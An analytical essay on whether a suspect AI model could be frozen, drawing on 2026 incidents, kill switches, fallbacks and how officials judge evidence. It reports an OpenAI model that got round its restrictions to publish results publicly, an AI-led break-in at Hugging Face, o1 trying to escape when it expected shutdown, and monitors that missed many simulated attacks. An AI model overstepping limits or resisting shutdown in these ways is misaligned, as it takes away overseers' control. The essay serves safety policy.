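OpenAI had paused and restored another internal model before the break-in came to light. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. A few staff were using it under supervision when it began to misbehave in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. It had been told to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but it got round its restrictions and published them on a public website.

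OpenAI withdrew access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can review what happened and let the model continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

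OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since. It gave up little by cutting off access and had a fairly clear fault to correct, and it seems to have handled this sensibly. However, the evidence of success comes from OpenAI itself and covers only those weeks. The essay also recommended close monitoring and the ability to pause a model, but the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in had run without the reasoning monitors OpenAI already used elsewhere.

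### What officials asked for

The first official reactions were muted. The FBI declined to comment on 23 July, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). The bans under discussion in Washington were on other companies' models. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on leading Chinese models, and dozens of AI companies campaigned against any ban on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion only with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused to assist.

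In August fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI's products posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm". *The great misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026) reports that they ordered the company to preserve its records of the break-in. Preserving records would not reduce an imminent risk, but prosecutors usually secure evidence before they ask a court for anything more. Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena in the last week of August.

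The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The demands did not require either company to withdraw a model.

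California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit like this can lead a court to restrict what a company does, but the company can keep operating in the meantime unless a judge grants an injunction. OpenAI was still selling its models in early December.

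On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month. An investigation could eventually lead the Commission to restrict a model's access to the EU market, but opening one wouldn't suspend anything. Some lawyers also argue that the law exempts research, including tests like OpenAI's.

### Why the business continued

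The record best supports the simplest explanation, that there was little deployment to freeze. The model that led the attack had no customers, and OpenAI shut it down itself, so a government order to withdraw it would have come too late to matter. That explanation doesn't cover why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale, or why OpenAI could release Astra less than two months after the break-in without officials objecting. The only documented reason for those decisions is OpenAI's view that its safeguards were good enough.

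Officials held back partly because they lacked legal power. The FTC and the states were relying on general consumer protection and corporate conduct laws, which are better suited to punishing a company afterwards than to stopping a model at once. Yet in June the Commerce Department had got Fable 5 switched off within hours, using export law in a way that lawyers doubted. It could have tried the same against GPT-5.6 Sol, but there is no sign that it did. So officials may have had a usable power and chosen not to use it, perhaps because they accepted OpenAI's account of its safeguards.

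The idea that customers and investors had too much at stake is plausible, because withdrawing Sol would have interrupted a great deal of work, but it is conjecture. No official has given that reason for leaving OpenAI alone, whereas Steven Mnuchin did give it for easing the sanctions on Rusal. No warning like George Osborne's letter about HSBC has become public either. Competition may have mattered more to OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its own safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. OpenAI was therefore losing time to a rival that kept training, and had a reason to keep its pause short.

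Some employees of the AI companies would accept a longer stop. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would spare the companies from having to withdraw a model that customers relied on, but Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face, for example, had only been used internally.

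## Whether every copy of a suspect model could be frozen

OpenAI took nine days to shut down an internal model. A model sold to the public runs in many more places, and its developer controls only some of them.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Hours |
| Clouds that resell it | Each cloud company | Hours or days |
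| Closed government or company networks | Whoever runs the network | Minutes to switch off, months to replace |
| Fine-tuned versions | Whoever hosts each one | Hours, once somebody has listed them |
| Models trained on its outputs | Whoever hosts each one | Unknown, since few people know which they are |
| Open-weight downloads | Everyone who has a copy | Never complete |
| Escaped copies | The owner of each machine | Unknown, perhaps never complete |

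The times for servers, clouds and closed networks draw on the Claude cases of 2026. The others are rough judgements.

### Finding the copies

Anthropic stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours by refusing requests, but one model name can cover several products. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it running in its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model (OpenAI, 2026). It removed one API version four days later, while a version from November 2024 remained the most recent fixed version (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI had no safety reason to remove every version at once. An emergency order would have to name every version or cover anything built on the same weights.

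Cloud companies that resell a model may also retire it on a different schedule from its developer. Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, asked on Microsoft's support forum whether a retirement notice also applied to Microsoft's cloud, because a live service depended on the answer. If customers can't tell which dates apply to them in a planned retirement, some will be unprepared for an emergency shutdown.

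The developer may be unable to switch off copies on a closed network such as the Pentagon's, but it at least knows who the customer is and can warn them.

Customers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it a little further on their own data. A developer or cloud company that hosts the fine-tuned version can switch it off along with the original if its records link the two. But further training may either remove a flaw or hide it, so the version's owner can argue for keeping it running because the flaw is gone, and nobody can quickly check whether that is true.

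A competitor can also train a new model on the suspect model's answers, a practice called *distillation*. The new model has its own weights, so stopping the original doesn't affect it. It may or may not share the original's faults. Developers usually forbid distillation, so competitors who do it have a reason to hide it, and a government would struggle to identify all the distilled models. Freezing every model that might have learned from the suspect one would stop a lot of useful work on weak evidence.

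Hugging Face can delete an open-weight model from its site, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep running and copying it. Large models need expensive servers, so many users rent them from hosting companies, and a government could order those companies to stop running the model. It couldn't do much about copies on people's own machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready various means of control are. Making models that run only on particular chips and limiting consumer computers both get the lowest rating, which is for ideas that lack even a working prototype. Limiting the release of dangerous models gets the highest rating, but that has to happen before anyone downloads them, which may be long before anyone suspects they are dangerous.

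If an AI agent reaches the internet but its weights are still only on the developer's servers, the developer can stop it there. Stopping it is harder once it has copied its weights to other people's machines. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing such a model through its internet address, and they consider shutdown fairly straightforward if every copy is in a datacentre. If copies have spread to many personal computers, they aren't sure anyone could stop the model. The last resorts they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Either would also cut off hospitals and banks, so a government would need to be very sure of the danger.

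They also propose making it harder for a rogue AI to gain resources. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelancing sites would check their customers' identities, or at least that they are human. A copy that can't rent a server or pay a worker is less dangerous even if nobody can find it. These checks would extend the refusal to honour an AI's money, described in the first section, to cases where nobody yet knows which customer is the AI. A stolen identity or a human accomplice would get round them.

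### When the fallback has the same flaw

A developer's successive models often share training data, methods or an earlier set of weights. If investigators find that a model is hiding its goals, they have to work out how it learned to do so. A mistake in the last stage of training may affect only that model. A problem in the base model, the version that exists before that stage, could affect every model built from it. If the developer trains all its models with the same badly designed reward, every model it sells could be affected.

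A wider freeze leaves customers with fewer models to fall back on. If the Commerce Department had suspected every Claude model in June 2026, customers would have had to leave Anthropic altogether.

Switching to a fallback model reduces the risk less if the fallback is likely to share the suspect model's fault. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that the newest model is hostile and, if it is, a 50% chance that its predecessor is too. Moving everyone to the predecessor would lower the chance that a hostile model is doing the work from 30% to 15%. Moving them to a rival's model with only a 10% chance of sharing the fault would lower it to 3%, but the rival may not have room for so many new customers.

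An older model that shares the flaw may still be tolerable, because it is less capable. Its developer could restrict it to work where it can't do much damage, such as answering customers' questions without access to payments. Its long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since a model that misbehaves only when it expects nobody to notice would have much the same record.

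### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access for users in the country. The ban ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. The ban is a rare chance to measure what people lose when an AI service suddenly disappears, although the technology has changed greatly since. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban's effect on programmers twice and got different results.

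*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with about 6,400 in Austria and France. It subtracted the change in the other two countries from the change in Italy to cancel out anything that affected all three. Its main measure was whether a user published a release, a version of a program ready for others to use.

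On the first two working days of the ban, the daily chance of publishing a release fell by about half, from about 2.4% to 1.2%, among Italian users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. It had recovered by the third working day. Users who listed no organisation showed no effect, and the broader measures of activity didn't change significantly for either group. With about 960 Italian users listing an organisation, the fall amounts to about 23 fewer releases over two days, which is a small number to base a conclusion on.

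Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before the ban and four after it began. Overall, the Italians' output didn't change significantly, except that on a given day they were about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or a request for a change). Experienced users accounted for most of that fall.

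Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the code they submitted. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about programming in 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners lost time because they couldn't spot the mistakes. They can't rule out that ChatGPT just distracted them. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, so few programmers would benefit from losing access today.

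Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Over the week, about 9% more people used Tor bridges, unlisted entrances to a network that hides its users' locations. Companies often forbid such tools on work computers, so the ban probably affected offices more than homes. But Italians could still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. A VPN would not have restored access to Fable 5 during its suspension, because Anthropic switched it off everywhere.

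Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that the ban reduced the stock market value of small and young firms the most. The asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper reports that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. A month without ChatGPT can't have destroyed that much of a company's value. Investors presumably feared a longer ban or stricter regulation. A government that freezes a model today could reduce such losses by saying early what would end the freeze.

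*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that financial analysts in Italy used less AI during the country's ChatGPT ban. They also published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. So some professionals already depended on ChatGPT four months after its launch.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI later said that some paying customers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

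*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #keep4o posts from that week. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had joined a protest, so they don't show how common either was among users in general.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, so that 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. Wu collected nearly 62,000 posts up to March 2026 and found that many users didn't accept the newer models as adequate replacements.

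OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as part of an ordinary upgrade, so bringing it back doesn't show that OpenAI would restore a model it thought dangerous. There were doubts about GPT-4o, though. OpenAI had withdrawn one update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" that November. Users' attachment to a model adds an obstacle that the earlier cases lacked. A car factory can use any supplier's aluminium that passes the tests, but some of GPT-4o's users wanted to keep it even if its replacement was better.

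In September 2025, OpenAI also began switching some conversations about sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model partway through, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A developer could use the same technique to replace a suspect model, and many users could carry on without doing anything.

### What outages interrupt

AI services already stop without warning fairly often. Ookla, the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, counted 51 days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Researchers have used such outages to see what people stop doing.

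*AIDA* (2026) examines traders who use automated programs to profit from the order in which a blockchain processes transactions. The table compares the number of accounts that released a new trading program around an eight-hour AI outage with the usual number.

| Day | Accounts releasing a new program |
|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% of usual |
| One day later | 82% |
| Two days later | 66% |
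| Three days later | 123% |

Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. The pattern stayed the same after accounting for cloud failures that might have blocked releases directly. Existing trading programs kept running because they didn't need AI to run. This makes a freeze less disruptive, since much of what AI has built will keep working. But any harmful program a suspect model has written will also keep working, and somebody will have to find it separately.

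Small investors trade less when ChatGPT is down. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) compared five-minute intervals and found that trading volume was 5.6% lower and the number of trades 6.3% lower during outages. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) also concludes from outages that many investors use ChatGPT in ways that affect the market.

These effects are modest, but an outage lasts hours and people expect it to end. The rebound in new trading programs suggests that some traders waited for service to return, which they couldn't do during a freeze of several months.

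How much AI adds to people's work is a better guide to the damage from a longer freeze. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180% but releases by only 30%. If developers lost every such tool and returned to their old pace, commits would fall by 64% and releases by 23%. A government that judged the damage by the tools' activity would therefore greatly overestimate it, at least for software.

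But developers might not manage their old pace. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) sets out a formal model in which relying on AI erodes people's own skills. When the AI fails, output falls by

*κ* × *z* × *b*,

where *b* is the gap between what the job demands and what the worker can do unaided, *z* is the severity of the failure, and *κ* is a constant. The AI that remains is also less useful in such a crisis. If *b* doubles over two years of heavy use, the loss from the same failure doubles too. The formula is an assumption and the paper does not measure it, but there are signs of growing reliance. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to join a study of productivity because they didn't want to work without AI. Lower pay also put some of them off, since METR had cut it from $150 to $50 an hour.

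### Room for the displaced work

Customers of a frozen model can switch to its rivals only if the rivals have enough computing power. Suppose the suspect model does 40% of all AI work and its rivals do the other 60%. If the rivals can expand by 15% at short notice, they can take on 9 of those 40 percentage points, and the other 31 would not get done.

A share of 40% is high but not absurd. LeCompte, in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, summarises a March 2026 paper that attributes nearly 80% of the use of large language models to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combined. If the three split that equally, each would have about 27%, and freezing one would leave about 16% of all the work unserved.

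This calculation leaves out the frozen developer's own hardware, which would be idle. The developer could run an older model on it if investigators had cleared that model. How much work the model could do depends on how much computing power it needs for each task.

| On the frozen developer's hardware | Displaced work it can do | Work left unserved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 31 |
| An older model needing twice the computing power per task | 20 | 11 |
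| An older model needing 1.5 times as much | about 27 | about 4 |
| An older model needing the same | all 31 | 0 |

The older model can take over all of the suspect model's work as long as it needs no more than about 1.3 times the computing power. Its work will usually be worse, but if that work is worth 80% as much, the loss falls from 31 points to about 6.

That difference could determine how long a government waits. Suppose, in the rule from the first section, that each lost point counts as 10 units of harm and that a freeze prevents 1,000 units if the suspicion is right. Without a fallback, the government should act once it puts the probability of danger above 31%. With the older model as a fallback, it should act above about 6%. If the probability starts at 1% and the odds double every month, the government would act after less than three months with the fallback, instead of five and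 a half without it.

The totals also don't show how much the urgency of each use varies. A hospital and a student writing an essay may use the same amount of computing power. A provider that had ranked its customers in advance could give its remaining capacity to the hospital, so the shortage would fall mostly on people who could wait. Without a ranking, the capacity will probably go to whoever pays most or reconnects fastest.

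Rivals' capacity may also disappear at the same time. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at once. 9to5Google's *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* reports that Google announced no outage of Gemini, though OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists it as affected. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had served as the fallback in June, was still down after most of the company's other models had recovered. An investigation might also rule out using the developer's hardware. If the suspect model had helped to write the software that runs the servers, engineers would have to check that software before they trusted anything else on it.

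### Shutdown powers in California and Europe

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). The requirement would have covered only models and modified versions under the developer's control, not weights that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

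It is reasonable to consider infrastructure, because switching off a model that helps run a power grid could kill people. But the clause would have given a developer a respectable reason to delay, one that would have grown stronger with every utility that started using the model. The developer would also have been judging its own product in an emergency. Requiring the developer to arrange substitutes beforehand would have addressed the same risk without weakening the case for a shutdown.

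The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing certain high-risk systems be able to stop them safely. Druzin and colleagues doubt how well this would work against a very capable AI. The European Commission gained stronger powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission could now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

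These powers apply only within the EU. A model banned in Europe could go on running in America, and Europeans could reach it as Italians reached ChatGPT. Losing its European customers would not make a misaligned model less dangerous. The threat of losing so large a market might still persuade a developer to fix or withdraw a model everywhere, but only if the developer expected the Commission to carry out the threat, and European firms that used the model would be asking the Commission not to.

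### Fallbacks and kill switches

Regulators could require AI providers to keep a weaker, better-understood model ready as a backup, as hospitals keep generators, and to practise switching to it. Providers would adapt customers' instructions to the backup in advance and agree which uses should get it first. Part of this exists already. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how business customers can keep some older models for a limited time while they move to new ones. A company could use that period to check that its software still works on the older model.

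Keeping two versions of everything working costs money, and most customers would never need the second. A more serious objection is that companies with a fallback may feel comfortable giving AI more critical work, and so depend on it more. Having a plan also doesn't ensure that officials will use it, as the Swiss showed with Credit Suisse. Regular drills would help with both problems, because a company that can't get through a morning on the older model would find out before an emergency.

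Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in critical settings. They recommend making emergency plans that are easy to carry out and giving each system only the permissions it needs for its task. They argue that these measures would be needed even with perfect alignment, because AI systems would still sometimes malfunction. But tight permissions make an AI less useful, and a company that imposes them may lose business to one that doesn't.

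Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to build the capacity for an emergency shutdown before they need it. Officials would have to know where AI chips are and be able to inspect datacentres and shut them off. They find no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting datacentres, but chips that securely report their own location aren't ready. They acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' power over AI. A switch that can stop any datacentre would also attract hackers, and a government could use it against a company it disliked. In August 2026, a federal judge found that the US government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

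Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes smaller switches that AI companies are working on. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells one that can halt a single request, an agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. The Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should stop working unless they have a valid licence. Countries with access to such chips would have to agree to require this, and the technology would have to be much harder to tamper with than it is today.

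The main objection to all of these is that a powerful AI runs on many machines, so shutting down one would not stop it. Somebody also has to notice that something is wrong. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 by running each of 40 simulated attacks ten times. The monitors caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20. The attacks were designed to be difficult, but a hostile model would also choose difficult ones.

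A model might also resist being switched off. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, explains that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once it has stopped. In tests that year, OpenAI's o1 model tried to escape in a small percentage of cases when it believed a shutdown was coming. Testers had strongly told it to pursue its goal no matter what, and it wasn't capable of really escaping. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a future model might persuade people to leave it on. GPT-4o's users campaigned for its return without such persuasion.

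OpenAI now requires staff to pause an agent when its monitoring reports that the agent may be doing something dangerous, unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Doubt therefore leads to a pause, whereas in most of the cases so far it led to more waiting. The rule works for an agent inside OpenAI because a mistaken pause does little harm. With a model that does 40% of the world's AI work, one false alarm could interrupt millions of people, and the company would soon be under pressure to drop the rule. A rule that moved customers to a tested fallback after 30 minutes would be easier to keep, since a mistake would give them slightly worse answers for a few hours.

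## Whether dependence delays recognition or only action

OpenAI's staff must pause an agent unless they can clear it within 30 minutes, so they know in advance what to do when they are unsure. Officials in the other cases had no such rule and took from a day to almost four years to decide. The table compares the cases, using HSBC to represent the large banks.

| Actor | How replaceable | Recognition delay | Decision delay | Execution delay | Did the cut-off hold? |
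|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian gas | Poorly, without new terminals and pipelines | 7–8 months from Gazprom's conduct in 2021, or nearly 8 years from Crimea | 44 months (LNG), 47 months (pipeline gas) | 14 months (LNG), 20 months (pipeline gas) | Not yet complete |
| Rusal | Metal fairly well, certified alumina only after about a year | Unknown | Unknown | 60 days planned | No: eased after 17 days, lifted after almost 10 months |
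| HSBC | Poorly, if it suddenly lost its charter | Up to about 6 years | No cut-off; settlement offered after 2 months | – | – |
| Claude at the Pentagon | The model in minutes, the work built on it in months | Unclear whether officials saw a danger | 3 days from the ultimatum | About 7 months | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Easily, for most users | 2–3 days | About 1 day | Hours | No: lifted after 18 days, once Anthropic had made changes |
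| OpenAI's prototype | No customers to lose it | 9 days from the break-in | 9 days, with execution | 9 days, with decision | Yes, with case-by-case exceptions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By rivals' models, with some disruption | – | No cut-off | – | – |

*(The decision delays for gas run from the invasion, and the execution delays assume that the EU keeps to its dates.)*

### What the delays vary with

Where a cut-off went ahead, it generally took longer the harder the actor was to replace. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, when most customers could return to the model they had used the week before. The Pentagon took seven months to remove a model that it had built into its software. The EU will have taken almost five years to cut off Russian LNG and more than five and a half to cut off Russian pipeline gas. OpenAI's prototype is a slight exception, since nobody outside the company used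 it and cutting it off still took nine days, partly because staff overlooked one version.

Dependence alone explains delays in deciding less well. Pentagon officials knew Claude would be hard to replace, yet Hegseth decided in three days because the order's six-month phase-out postponed most of the disruption. Treasury listed Rusal without warning, although Rusal's alumina customers had no other supplier, because Treasury didn't understand the alumina trade. It backed down once it did. What officials believe about an actor's replaceability seems to govern how fast they decide, and how replaceable the actor really is then affects whether they stick to the decision.

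The size of the suspected harm is a much worse explanation for the order in which officials acted. If they had moved fastest where they feared the most harm, Europe would have given up Russian gas first, and Fable 5, whose safeguards had a gap that Anthropic called narrow, would have come near the end. This comparison is a little unfair, because it should count only the harm a cut-off would prevent, and an embargo wouldn't have ended the war. Russia's fuels are a better test, because sales of coal, oil and gas all helped pay for the same war and the same 27 governments decided on each. They took six weeks to decide on coal and almost four years to decide on pipeline gas.

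Vetoes are a serious rival explanation. A single department or company made every quick decision in the table, while the slow ones on gas needed agreement among many governments. But vetoes can't explain why coal was cut off before gas, since the same governments held them. The use of vetoes also partly reflects dependence, as when Hungary held up the oil embargo to protect the pipeline crude it relied on.

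The law also made it harder to act. A money-laundering conviction would have forced a review of HSBC's charter, and long-term contracts kept companies buying LNG. But a weak legal position doesn't always stop an official who wants to act. Lutnick got Fable 5 switched off with a legal theory that many lawyers doubted.

Doubt about the charge explains little of the difference in how long authorities took to act. HSBC was ready to confess and Russia invaded openly, yet in these cases authorities waited longest or never cut the actor off. The accusation against Claude was weak enough for a court to strike down one of the two designations, but the decision to cut it off took three days. Doubt mattered more afterwards, when Pentagon staff were slow to carry out an order they thought mistaken.

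Six cases are too few to settle whether dependence delays recognition or only action. Dependence was also an obvious issue from the start in all six, so they can't show how often a government cuts off a vital supplier without much fuss.

### Demanding more proof

Dependence might make officials demand more proof before they act on a suspicion. It might also make them less likely to believe the suspicion or look hard for evidence. These effects call for different remedies, because better evidence helps officials who don't see the danger but not those who see it and are held back by the economic harm that acting would cause.

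A higher standard of proof follows from the decision rule in the first section, so it requires no self-deception. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, treats recognition and action as separate problems. Relying on people to switch off a dangerous AI works only if they can judge when to do it and then act on that judgement, and they may prefer to keep enjoying what the AI gives them. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method that engineers use to trace accidents in aircraft and power plants. One of the failures they list is a human controller who recognises that an AI system should be taken offline but won't do it because a business or public service depends on the system or powerful people have invested in it.

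HSBC is the clearest example of dependence delaying only action, because the authorities no longer doubted what the bank had done and more proof would have changed nothing. In that case, as with Europe's gas purchases after March 2022, officials thought acting would do too much harm even if the charge was true, which is the extreme end of the rule. Fable 5 is at the other end, because few people depended on it and Lutnick acted on evidence that outsiders found weak.

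The best statistical support is Brown and Dinç's finding that governments were slower to close a failing bank when the country's other banks were weak, although overworked examiners might also explain the delay.

### Believing it less

Germany before the invasion is the main case for the idea that dependence changes what people believe, but dependence alone can't explain why its economy ministry saw no risk in Nord Stream 2. Lithuania had depended on Gazprom even more and saw the danger years earlier. Unlike Lithuanians, German firms and ministers had profited from the trade and defended it in public.

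Psychologists call it *motivated reasoning* when people's wishes affect how they weigh evidence. Several experiments have tested whether money is enough to cause it.

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed people a chart of an asset's past prices and paid them for predicting a later price accurately. They also received an award that rose with the later price for some people and fell as it rose for others. Those who gained from a high price predicted significantly higher prices. If they had wanted to reduce their risk, they should have predicted lower prices, so that the accuracy bonus would make up for a disappointing award. The bias was smaller when the chart left less uncertainty about the later price, but paying more for accuracy didn't reduce it.

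In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked participants to identify patterns on a screen, some of which meant that they might get an electric shock or lose money. Misreading a pattern couldn't prevent the shock or the loss, so participants were better off being accurate. They were still worse at recognising the patterns that signalled a possible shock or loss, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. The effect disappeared when participants stood to gain money rather than lose it. An official considering a cut-off faces a loss and usually has ambiguous evidence, which is the combination that produced the most wishful thinking.

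Other results suggest otherwise. Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, found no tendency to give good financial news more weight than bad. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, ran a test with more than 1,500 people. Participants first guessed a number, such as the share of children who survive a certain leukaemia, choosing a value they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A message then told them that the truth was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants had to say how likely it was to have come from the truthful one. Because they had called both directions equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about which source had sent it.

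| Kind of news | How much more people trusted the welcome version |
|---|---|
| Good news about the world | –0.2 percentage points (no effect) |
| News that suited their political party | 5.3 points |
| News that they had done better than expected | 8.5 points |

People didn't believe things merely because the things would be nice. They did so when their politics or their opinion of themselves was involved.

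These results are compatible if wishful thinking requires both a personal stake and ambiguous evidence. Most of the good news in Thaler's test concerned other people. Mayraz and Engelmann's group gave participants a personal stake and found less bias where the evidence was clearer. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and Barron's null finding on money is still evidence against a large effect from financial stakes alone.

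Having publicly defended the supplier may therefore distort a minister's judgement more than the country's dependence does. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that people who have put their money and reputation into an AI project find it harder to admit problems that would mean shutting it down. A new minister who depends on the same supplier but never praised it might judge it more accurately.

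Dislike of the remedy can also affect belief in the problem. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of this effect. Part of Republicans' scepticism about environmental science seems to come from their dislike of the solutions usually proposed. In the fourth study, supporters of gun control were similarly sceptical about a crime problem. In Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), Campbell says, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." The participants' objections were ideological rather than financial, but a government that hears about a hostile supplier and an unaffordable embargo in the same briefing is in a comparable position.

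### How a small bias adds up

Thaler's model makes it possible to estimate how much delay a bias might cause. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true:

log-odds after the news = log-odds before + weight of the evidence + *φ* × *m*

Here *m* is how much more the person wants the news to be true than false, and *φ* is how prone they are to motivated reasoning. When *φ* is zero, only the evidence affects their judgment. A gap of 5.3 points around an even chance corresponds to cutting the odds by about 10% for each unwelcome piece of news.

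In the earlier example, a government starts at a probability of 1%, needs to reach 30%, and receives evidence that doubles the odds every month. The table applies the same bias to each report, however weak.

| How the month's evidence arrives | Months to reach 30% without bias | Months with bias |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Four weaker reports | 5.4 | about 14 |
| Eight still weaker reports | 5.4 | never |

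With eight reports a month, each is so weak that the discount outweighs it, and the government grows *less* suspicious as the evidence accumulates. These delays are only illustrative, because the figure for the bias comes from American party politics and people may not discount a weak report as heavily as a strong one. But signs of a misaligned AI may well arrive as a series of small oddities. OpenAI saw an unauthorised message in May, an alarm in June and an outage in early July. It found an acceptable response to each, but someone who looked at all three together would have been harder to reassure.

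Groups can make this worse. Benabou (2013) models people who work together and choose how to interpret bad news. Denial spreads when it harms others, because if my colleagues ignore a problem, my prospects get worse and the truth becomes more unpleasant for me to face. In a hierarchy, both realism and delusion spread from the leaders down. The model doesn't measure how often this happens in ministries or companies.

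Amazon is a counterexample, because its chief executive reported the gap in Fable 5's safeguards even though the company had billions invested in Anthropic. OpenAI took five weeks to describe its break-in as misalignment, but staff needed some of that time to read the records, so the delay is weaker evidence of biased belief than its length suggests.

### Looking less hard

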